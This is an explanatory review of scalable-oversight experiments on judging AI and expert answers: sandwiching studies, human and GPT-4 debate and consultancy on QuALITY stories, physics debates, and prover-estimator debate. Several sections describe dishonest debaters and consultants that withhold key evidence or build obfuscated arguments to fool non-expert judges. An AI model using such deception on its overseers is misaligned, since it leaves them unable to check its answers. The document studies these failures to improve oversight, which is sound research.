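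In mathematics, participants who used GPT-4o, the stronger model, did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the participant the right answer in only 36% of them, so most of the errors did not come from participants stubbornly rejecting a right answer. Participants often asked a related but different question, or left out information that the problem needed. A long conversation may therefore not help a non-expert who doesn't know what to ask.

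Longer conversations with a model don't necessarily help more in practical work either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access to language models reduced the time and number of attempts that novices needed for cell culture. But participants who exchanged more text with the models per session were no more likely to succeed at it. The trial recorded how much participants used the models but didn't assign it, so struggling participants may have asked for more help.

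### Web search as the alternative

People who search the web without seeing an AI's answer are closer to the missing group. The ten who did this in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues did about as well on average as people who saw an AI answer first, but their scores varied widely. Two got about 88% and 90% right, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others got 50% and 58%. Some laypeople can evidently do very well with about twenty minutes and a search engine.

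In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave online workers a more realistic task, checking the accuracy of sentences that Google's Gemini models had written for users. Workers who could search the web but had no AI assistance were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But workers without AI assistance were more accurate than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

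Jain and colleagues then showed workers different parts of the fact-checker's output on these difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When workers also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the fact-checker was right and worse where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. The 2022 participants who asked for quotations and then checked them had found a similar method on their own.

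In a later round, drawn from the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7% and the quotations no longer helped. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice. The workers had also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour in the first round to 13 in the last, so extra time may have contributed to the 7.6-point gain. This is only weak evidence, because the 13-an-hour figure averages over aided and unaided groups, and the experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of practice.

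The longest time allowance is in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which gave biology novices up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. It compared people who could use several language models with people who had only the internet. Ten people without science backgrounds did the question sets, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 with science backgrounds typically did a single coding task each. Accuracy was 4.16 times as high with the models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so in this study ample time and internet access did not make up for the lack of models.

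This seems to conflict with the results of Recchia and colleagues, whose ten searchers did no worse without an AI answer. The tasks differed, because Zhang's novices often had to work out an answer instead of judging one. The assistants' relative strength probably mattered too. The AI that Recchia's participants saw was right hardly more often than people who searched by themselves, so it had little to add. Zhang and colleagues used 2025 models that often scored higher alone than the novices using them.

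None of these studies randomly assigned people either to discuss answers with an assistant or to research the same answers unaided for the same amount of time.

### How assistants have changed since 2022

Participants in 2022 beat an assistant that was right on about two thirds of the questions at best, made elementary mistakes and was bad at arithmetic. Anthropic's web page for the paper by Bowman and colleagues now links to an announcement that Claude, the company's current assistant, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem largely autonomously over 11 days. Zhang's participants could use an assistant that searched the web for sources and wrote a research report, so a judge today need not rely on a model's memory, as the 2022 participants had to on MMLU.

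As assistants improve, judges can reach higher accuracy by deferring to them and have fewer errors to correct. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people working alone. They expect the advantage found in 2022 to shrink as models acquire the knowledge that only the human participants had. Contradictions will also be harder to find in the answers of a model that is consistently mistaken or competently deceives the judge.

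Sandwiching experiments are harder to set up now. Bowman and colleagues could choose questions on which experts were clearly better than the assistant. In Zhang's study, novices with language models outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores were available, even though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

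## Debates that last as long as the judge wants

The assistant in the 2022 sandwiching experiment made mistakes, but nobody had told it to mislead anyone. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judges faced informed parties who were trying to win, half of whom defended a wrong answer. The researchers did not let the judges read the story, and they set no limit on the number of rounds. The judges chose how much time to use, which the researchers measured in rounds, not minutes.

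### How a session runs

Nineteen people at New York University served as both judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Between February and August 2023 they completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies on QuALITY's science fiction stories. The researchers used questions from the hard subset and dropped those that untimed readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two, because a debater could have won them with one quotation. Each question had two possible answers, and in 91% of debates judges initially put each answer's probability within five points of 50%.

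A debate begins with that estimate. Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, and from the second round on they reply in turn. A speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations, which the software highlights to show the judge they are genuine. After each round the judge comments or asks questions, gives a new probability for each answer, and either stops or takes a small penalty to continue. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the software withholds both speeches until both are ready.

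In a consultancy, the consultant may write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so the total amount of text is the same as in a debate. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending but not whether it is correct. A dishonest consultant therefore can't just refuse to answer questions, since that would look suspicious.

### What another round has to be worth

The judge's score is

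score = log2(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6 before any penalty. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. The score affected only their place on a leaderboard, because the university paid them by the hour.

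If a judge is justifiably 80% sure, the expected score from stopping is 0.8 × log2(0.8) + 0.2 × log2(0.2) = −0.72. The 0.72 is the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Another round lowers the score by 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to reduce the uncertainty to less than 0.67 bits, which is the uncertainty of someone about 82.4% sure. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty by similar reasoning, calculating that a judge who is 90% sure would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points.

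This makes the penalty for another round sound smaller than it is. Judges can't count on becoming more confident, because a judge who expects the next round to support an answer should already be more confident in it. Suppose the next round is equally likely to move our judge from 80% to 90% or to 70%. The remaining uncertainty would then be 0.47 or 0.88 bits, an average of 0.675. On average, the round would remove slightly less than 0.05 bits, so a judge who cared only about the leaderboard would stop, even though the judge knows the round would shift the estimate by ten points.

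The penalty is meant to stop judges from prolonging a debate until they have seen the whole story. With an average story of 27,700 characters and at most 500 quoted characters per round, that would take at least 55 rounds and lose the judge almost 2.8 points. A judge who starts at 50% can gain at most one point from perfect knowledge, and the penalty for 20 rounds would cancel that gain. In practice, judges stopped far earlier. Debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultancies 5.8%, so judges were mostly weighing arguments rather than reading the story piece by piece.

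### Accuracy and rounds

Michael and colleagues also ran sessions in which GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters or consultant. All of the judges were people.

| Who argued | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | −0.89 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | −1.20 |
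| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | −1.16 |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy (p = 0.04). Corrected for guessing, the two accuracies are 0.68 and 0.48. Some of the official answers were wrong or arguable, and the debaters' ratings of them suggest that even a perfectly informed judge would score only about 92.5%. If judges would have scored 50% without help, debate closed 80% of the gap between 50% and 92.5%, and consultancy closed 56%. Both the judge's time and the informed parties' help contributed to these gains, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

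Human consultancy was less accurate than human debate and also ran longer, but the extra rounds did not necessarily make judges less accurate. Judges who remained unsure had a reason to continue, and consultants gave them less useful information. A round of human debate improved the judge's estimate by an average of 0.09 bits, almost twice the scoring penalty for a round, while a round of human consultancy improved it by 0.01 bits, a fifth of the penalty. The average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping.

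Judges were right 74% of the time but scored worse than someone who never guessed, because the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily and judges made a fair number of them. Even in human debates, where judges were better calibrated, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

Additional rounds with GPT-4 also gave judges little new evidence. In debates it supplied only 127 characters of new quotations per round, compared with 362 from the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared. Judges complained that they couldn't reliably get it to quote more. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. In consultancies, they were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time.

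### The same question in three rounds and in eleven

Michael and colleagues published several transcripts chosen to illustrate particular points. Two of them are about the same question, why Pashkov, a Russian spy in *The Cool War*, sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer, that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans, is tempting because he tells them he favours "any disturbance close to the United States".

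The dishonest debater quoted that line in the first round, and the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The honest debater then pointed out that Pashkov betrays the Cubans later in the story, and in the third round quoted a sentence in which Pashkov, having stolen an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. The judge, who would have chosen the wrong answer after the first round, then gave the right answer a 99% probability and ended the debate.

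The consultancy lasted eleven rounds. The consultant was defending the wrong answer and kept returning to the line about disturbances. The judge asked what evidence a dishonest debater would use for the other answer, then requested a plot summary and the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested but never quoted the sentence about the invoice in the car. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, despite suspecting that the consultant was hiding something. The penalties and the error together brought the score below −1.8.

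These questions were sensible, and the judge could have gone on asking similar ones for another hour. But the decisive sentence was a tiny part of the story, and someone who hadn't read the story had no way of knowing where to look. In another consultancy, a very persistent judge succeeded by asking the consultant to fill in the text between particular quotations. Michael and colleagues call that outcome atypical and attribute 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies to the judge's failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

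### Verdicts that came too early

In debates, by contrast, some judges stopped while an honest debater was still there to correct them. In human debates, 25% of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, and another 8% came right after the judge switched answers. In both cases, the debaters had no chance to respond to the reasoning behind the verdict.

One judge read the opening statements about a story called *The Avenger*, moved from 50% to 70% for the wrong answer, and ended the debate. The judge wrote that this was unusually early but that any follow-up was unlikely. At 70%, 0.88 bits of uncertainty remained, so it was worth a 0.05-point penalty to find out whether the honest debater had a reply.

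These percentages describe few cases. With 84% accuracy, judges were wrong in about 24 of the 154 debates, so roughly six errors came after one round and two after a last-minute switch. If another round had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen to about 90%. Some errors would probably have remained, and longer debates might have led some judges to abandon right answers. Michael and colleagues classified only the wrong verdicts, so their figures don't show how often judges who stopped after one round were right.

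They suggest requiring judges to continue for at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind. They also suspect that judges stopped early because another round took effort, which they hadn't considered when they set the penalty. The penalty may have contributed too, since it discourages judges from continuing even when another round would be quite informative. Letting the debaters decide when to stop had not worked either. In a pilot, debates without a judge's questions often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been.

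Besides asking for more rounds, a judge can use extra time to reread the transcript. In 38% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater had already made, and rereading might have been enough to correct those. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, which rereading could not have supplied. Some verdicts had both problems.

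### How much weight the ten-point difference can bear

One critic argued online that the result was close to negative. The samples were small, and only one difference in accuracy among the four settings was significant, the one between human debate and human consultancy (p = 0.04). Michael replied that he and his colleagues had planned that comparison as their main one, although they had not corrected for multiple tests. He estimated that each human debate took about two person-hours, which makes large samples hard to collect. He also thought that the benefit of debate should grow with the expertise gap, which in this experiment was only knowledge of a story that takes about half an hour to read.

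The criticism of the evidence seems fair, because the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points. The true effect could be anything from almost zero to twenty points. Halving the margin would take four times as many sessions, or roughly 2,000 person-hours if consultancies take about as long as debates. The comparison also has a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. The team developed the consultancies only in June 2023, after participants had been judging debates for months. The difference remained barely significant when Michael and colleagues adjusted for who was judging (p = 0.049), but this doesn't adjust for a judge's greater practice with debates.

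Another of the researchers replied that more careful judges could probably reach at least 90% in debates, whereas errors in consultancies seemed harder to prevent. He and Michael had judged 36 human debates between them without a mistake. If their true accuracy had been 84%, they would have had about a 0.2% chance of a perfect record. But the record is less impressive because they were singled out afterwards as the two best judges. They had also helped to design the procedure, so ordinary raters may not match them even with plenty of time.

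The experiment was far from a practical way to save labour, because three people together spent an estimated two person-hours on a question, four times as long as the judge would have needed to read the story. The method would make economic sense only if the judge could not acquire the missing knowledge so quickly, or if machines did the debating.

### Three rounds for everyone

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, used language models as the debaters. In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers chose 21 of 30 online workers as human judges because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions from QuALITY's hard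 subset, again with two options and no access to the story.

Judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. In a separate test with 24 other questions, people who saw only the question and the two options were right 60% of the time. The options evidently hinted at the answer, so 50% may be too low a baseline for Michael's judges as well. If the baseline is 60% and the ceiling is again 92.5%, debate closed 86% of the gap between unaided judges and informed readers. That ceiling comes from a different selection of questions, and if it were 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap.

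Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, partly because Michael's judges had tended to stop too early. Three was the fewest that let each debater make a case, attack the opponent's and answer the opponent's attack. They also capped each transcript at 900 words. Judges still decided how long to spend reading.

The researchers report more than 1,000 hours of judging and 6,476 judgments over the whole project, or a little over nine minutes per judgment if the hours cover all of them. This average is only a rough guide to the main test because it includes practice rounds and sessions in which the judge asked questions. At the reading speed that Pang and colleagues assumed for QuALITY, 900 words take four to five minutes and a full story takes 25. Judges could thus get most of the benefit of reading the story in perhaps a third of the time, if they had only one question to answer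 about it.

Judges who could comment or ask questions after each round were just as accurate as judges who read a finished debate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions should let judges direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Questions may not have helped because a judge who doesn't know the story can ask for better evidence but can't say which sentence to quote. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the matter. In consultancies, 74% of the errors involved key evidence that the judge had failed to extract.

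Longer arguments didn't make much difference either. In an earlier experiment with 578 judgments, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Accuracy in debates without questions stayed between 86% and 92% across all the experiments with GPT-4 models, so length is unlikely to have had a large effect. However, of the 16 judges who answered a survey, nine found longer arguments easier to judge, and seven thought more than three rounds would be useful. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round.

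Neither Khan nor Michael randomly assigned human judges to debates with different numbers of rounds. Their experiments show that two or three rounds can be enough for high accuracy, but not what more rounds would add.

### More judges instead of longer debates

An employer can also use extra time to add judges. Khan and colleagues had several people judge each question, then calculated how accurate they would have been as a group. Combining up to six verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. At nine minutes per verdict, six judges need slightly less than an hour in total. Neither changing the length of the arguments nor letting judges ask questions raised accuracy as much.

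Part of this gain may come from averaging out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'. When different people judge different debates on the same question, a bad choice of quotations in one debate may not recur in the next. Khan and colleagues leave open how much each source contributed. Pooling worked much less well in the 2022 sandwiching experiment on exam questions, where four people questioned the same assistant and often adopted its errors with great confidence.

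The judges' confidence was more useful here than in that experiment. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. An employer could accept these verdicts and send the other 35% of questions to someone who had read the story. Khan's judges tended to be underconfident, while Michael's were overconfident at the top of the scale. One possible reason is that Khan's judges could not report more than 95% confidence.

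### Opinions, and knowledge that does not fit in a quotation

Hardly anyone has a prior opinion about Pashkov and the Cubans, and Michael and colleagues point out that they didn't test judges with strong views. The 2025 study of claims about COVID-19 did test such judges, and its sceptical participants gained only seven points from a debate between AI systems. In Khan's study, judges who read a debate scored 28 points higher than unaided judges. The topics and procedures differed in many ways, so prior opinions may explain only part of the difference. But another round of evidence from one side's sources may not be enough for people who already distrust them.

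Both QuALITY experiments also relied on quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. Michael and colleagues also raise doubts about knowledge that experts have built up from many examples or can't put into words. A debater can quote the sentence about the invoice in fewer than 250 characters, and any judge can understand it. But a physicist's reason for rejecting a plausible argument may depend on years of training that the judge lacks, and there may be no short passage to quote.

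## Physics debates and arguments too long to check

A single quotation is less likely to settle a debate about physics than a debate about a story. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate on short, counterintuitive problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give an example in *Writeup*. An ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

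When floating ice with air trapped inside it melts, the water level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water, the meltwater weighs as much as the ice did, and the air weighs almost nothing. But in a debate about a similar iceberg in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes, so that it displaces more water and the tub overflows. To a layperson, that argument may sound as scientific as the correct one.

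Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, but they did not report reaching this target. Their evidence about longer times is informal and comes from an earlier stage, when they were still trying out different subjects. Workers on Mechanical Turk had rushed through the task, so the team switched to "very smart and motivated judges" who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour. The debates still didn't work reliably, so the extra time evidently didn't make up for a bad procedure. The team gave no accuracy figures and didn't assign different times to different judges, so one can't calculate how much the extra time helped.

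### How the rules changed

In the early debates, both sides could write whatever they liked in short statements. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or replied with questions of their own. One honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The opponent asked what uneven density meant, then demanded an explanation of something else. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. More rounds would have given judges more to read without helping them settle the disagreement.

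The team therefore made the debaters narrow the dispute. In each round, the debaters each supported their own position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says nine. When pressed for details, the debater says that five of the nine are no larger than 10, and then that two of those five lie between 5 and 10. The judge then has to check only a handful of numbers.

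The dishonest debater can still avoid being refuted, because "between 5 and 10" may or may not include 5. If it does, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, there is only one. The iceberg argument relies on the same kind of ambiguity. When the air escapes, the ice alone displaces more water, but the ice and air together do not. A debater can switch between these meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which step the opponent challenges. Explaining the switch takes more than the 250 characters the rules allowed, and a layperson may not follow the explanation anyway.

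To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before it was clear which answer would be convenient. If the opponent is an AI system, one can save a copy at that point. For human debaters, the team suggested questioning a teammate who has seen the debate only up to then. The judge reads only the parts of the questioning that a debater quotes, so the rest takes none of the judge's time.

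By December 2020, the debates had more rules. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a small penalty for choosing the next topic, which stops a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever. They also changed how probabilities were scored. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. The new scoring penalised overconfidence enough that it gave honest debaters the better score on average.

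The researchers also screened the judges, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges were attentive and could reason but lacked physics knowledge, so they are a better test of whether more time helps than hurried workers would be.

### One flaw that nobody can find

The remaining problem first appeared when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that, without friction, both would squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one pipe would squirt farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Giving a layperson an hour to judge the debate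 would hardly have helped, since the honest expert couldn't have shown them where the mistake was.

Barnes and Christiano call such a case an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both debaters know is wrong even though neither can say which step is at fault. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct one deliberately.

Suppose the debater must defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a related statement, A, that has about an even chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. At least one of these two steps must be wrong, since otherwise F would be true. But an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which step to attack. The debater then supports each step in the same way, with another uncertain statement. In Barnes and Christiano's formal version, every split doubles the number of steps and leaves exactly one of them false, so ten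 splits produce 1,023 true steps and one false one.

Narrowing the dispute helps the dishonest debater here, although it worked well for the primes. At each split, the honest debater has to guess which half contains the flaw, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If any guess is wrong, the debate ends on a true statement and the judge sides with the dishonest debater.

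Telling judges to distrust any long argument in which every step must hold would also count against honest arguments, which often have the same form in physics. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments to compare with the dishonest ones. One already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

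### What more checking achieves

If one flaw is hidden at random among n steps, a judge who can check k of them finds it with probability k/n. If the judge recognises the flaw only a fraction r of the time when checking the step that contains it, the probability falls to r × k/n. When r is zero, the probability is zero no matter how many steps the judge checks.

Suppose half of all arguments are sound and half contain one flaw in 1,024 steps. A judge needs two minutes per step and accepts the argument unless they find a flaw. The judge's accuracy is then 0.5 + r × k/(2n), which gives the following percentages.

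| Time spent | Steps checked | Recognises every flaw | Recognises half | Recognises none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 15 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| Ten hours | 300 | 64.6 | 57.3 | 50.0 |
| Thirty-four hours | 1,024 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 50.0 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the judge never mistakes a sound step for a flawed one. If the judge made that mistake once in a hundred steps and rejected any argument with a suspected flaw, they would reject 95% of the sound arguments after ten hours of checking. Accuracy would be 51%, about the same as after half an hour.

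More time helps a judge much more when a wrong argument has many flaws. If one step in ten were false, a judge who could recognise false steps would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one by checking fifteen steps at random. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that one can trust an argument if it is short enough to check in full, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. They doubt that arguments of either kind can justify many important decisions.

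Experts often reach their conclusions without inspecting each step of an argument. Barnes, for example, could reject the argument about the pipes because she trusted the conservation of energy. One reader suggested that the honest debater should open a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is of the suspicious kind. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be only a feeling, acquired from solving many physics problems, that one approach is messy and another clean. A judge without that experience cannot check the feeling, however much time they have.

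The evidence for all this is a small number of examples that the researchers built themselves. As far as they could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. But when a reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws, they said they hadn't done so systematically. Some of the flaws may be easier to find than they thought.

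Michael and colleagues later looked for obfuscated arguments in their debates about stories and didn't find them to be a significant problem. Their result is less reassuring about physics. A debater with half an hour can reread a whole story and find the passage that refutes a false claim, but no amount of rereading would have shown Barnes where the argument about the pipes went wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

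Theorists have tried to design rules under which obfuscation gives no advantage. Under the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that the debaters must write out the whole argument. For a computer program, that would mean documenting every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

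Their alternative still narrows the dispute but changes who has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim down into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true instead of attacking any of them. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. At the last level, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error, or loses them if the error is in the opposite direction to the one the prover named.

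A dishonest prover might split a false claim into ten smaller ones, one of them false, without either debater knowing which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can only choose at random and will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by just ten percentage points. After another split of the same kind, the error is at most one point, so the prover gains very little. Here the dishonest prover has to find an error, whereas in the earlier debates an honest critic lost by failing to find the flaw.

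Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under these rules, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using vastly more computation than the prover. The proof that honest provers win requires their arguments to be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ should be small. Their example is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

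By contrast, an argument with 1,024 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 1,024, because a 1-in-1,024 chance of error per step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. Splitting it in half ten times reduces ρ to 2 at each level, but the guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, or 1/2,048 of a point in this case. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that margin for it to tell honest provers from dishonest ones, and the computation it needs grows with the inverse square of the error allowed. The method therefore offers least for long physics arguments of the kind that Barnes and Christiano drew up. If a correct argument has no stable version, the prover loses, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as the safer mistake.

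They also assume that the honest prover can answer every smaller claim in the argument, and that the judge's verdict at the last level is correct. The method can therefore spare a judge from checking a thousand steps, but it can't help if the judge wouldn't recognise the flaw in a single step.

These results are theorems. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the proof of the main theorem fail, and three of the authors corrected this in the July 2026 version. The theorems don't show that people could play either role, or that non-experts could judge the final claims in a subject such as physics. In the proof, the estimator finds its probabilities by playing the same prover many times and adjusting them, which a computer program can do but a human debater would struggle to.

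### Dividing the work among many people

Perhaps an argument with a thousand steps, too long for one judge to check, could be split among a thousand judges who each check one step. Ought, a non-profit research group, tested how far people can divide up their thinking like this.

In the first experiments, described by Ought (2018), groups of seven to ten people answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each person usually had 90 seconds for one small piece of the problem and could pass further questions on to others. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when divided this way, so the groups finished only a few in their one-hour sessions. The time limit also made people frantic. Ought concluded that it was better to limit how much each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters, than to limit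 how long they could think.

Ought also had people work on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes, then handed the puzzle to the next person with notes. After 281 turns on 40 puzzles, or about 47 hours, they had solved four. Participants were slow to learn that they should help the next person make progress rather than get as far as possible themselves, and some introduced bugs that later participants had to deal with. The experiment doesn't show how much the handovers hurt performance, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, and nobody worked alone for the same total time.

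These participants had to produce answers. In 2019, Ought turned to evaluating answers, partly because that is often easier. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide between two answers about a music review, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious one. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge had to decide which reply was honest, if necessary by asking further questions. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question.

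Ought (2020) ran the largest experiment, which was simpler. Its employees read Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote one claim about each that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They supported the claim with quotations, either directly or through several smaller claims, and a colleague added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The experiment limited judges to reading a few hundred characters, and Ought gives no figures for how long they took.

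The analysis covers 49 reviews. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, with a median estimate of 50%. Accuracy was 65% when quotations supported the claim directly and 69% when smaller claims linked the quotations to the main claim. The version with smaller claims used 1,552 judgments, about four and a half times the 344 used in the simpler version, and its four-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

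Both figures are also inflated, because Ought chose the pass mark and the way of combining judgments after seeing the results. Under two other settings, the elaborate version's accuracy was 59% and 55%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Even at the most favourable setting, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

Ought examined the nine false claims that judges accepted under one of the less favourable settings. In eight cases, the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations from a review called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seems to fit. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that they were immature people in their twenties, but the signs were scattered through the text and hard to condense into a short quotation.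 Judges would not have found them by spending more time on the same few hundred characters.

The same setting rejected twelve true claims. In half of these cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when a critic conveys approval over a whole paragraph without stating it. The employees' mistakes in writing the claims or choosing the evidence contributed to eight of the rejections. Every step had to pass, so a single mistake that left a step badly supported was enough to get a true claim rejected.

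These experiments give little reason to think that many short sessions can replace a long one when the judgment depends on context. A 5,000-character review takes about five minutes to read, and one reader would have had all the context that people making an average of 32 separate judgments per review failed to piece together. Ought didn't test how well ordinary readers would do with the full text. But in the study by Khan and colleagues, pooling the verdicts of people who had each read a whole debate raised accuracy. For a text that one person can read in a sitting, having several people read all of it is probably better than giving each a fragment. Ought's longer-term aim was to evaluate claims about entire collections of books, which are too long for any single session, but its experiments were far smaller.

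## Half an hour of web search on graduate-level science questions

Unlike Ought's judges, who could each read only a few hundred characters, the non-experts who tested GPQA could read anything on the web. GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023 to test language models. Experts wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching. Other experts in the same field then answered them, as did skilled people from other fields.

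According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question and got 34% right. The experts, who had or were working towards PhDs in the field, got 65%. If both groups guessed evenly among the four options whenever they didn't find the answer, the non-experts found it for 12% of the questions and the experts for 53%. On that assumption, the non-experts spent more than four hours searching for each answer they found.

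Rein and colleagues also give a figure of 74% for the experts. For this figure, they counted an expert as agreeing with the question writer if the expert later recognised having made a mistake. This happened in a quarter of the 35% of cases where their answers differed, which adds about nine points to the original 65%. The 74% figure is a sensible estimate of how many questions have an answer that experts can agree on, but 65% is the fairer comparison with the non-experts, who got no credit for mistakes they might have recognised later.

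### Whether the half hour helped

GPQA had no group of non-experts who answered in five minutes or without the web, so these scores don't show how much half an hour of searching helped. If non-experts would have scored 25% without the search, it closed 9 of the 40 points between them and the experts, or 23% of the gap. If general scientific knowledge would have got them to 32%, the search closed only 6%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that GPQA's wrong options were designed to attract non-experts, so they might also have scored below 25% without searching. If they would have scored 18%, the search closed about a third of the gap.

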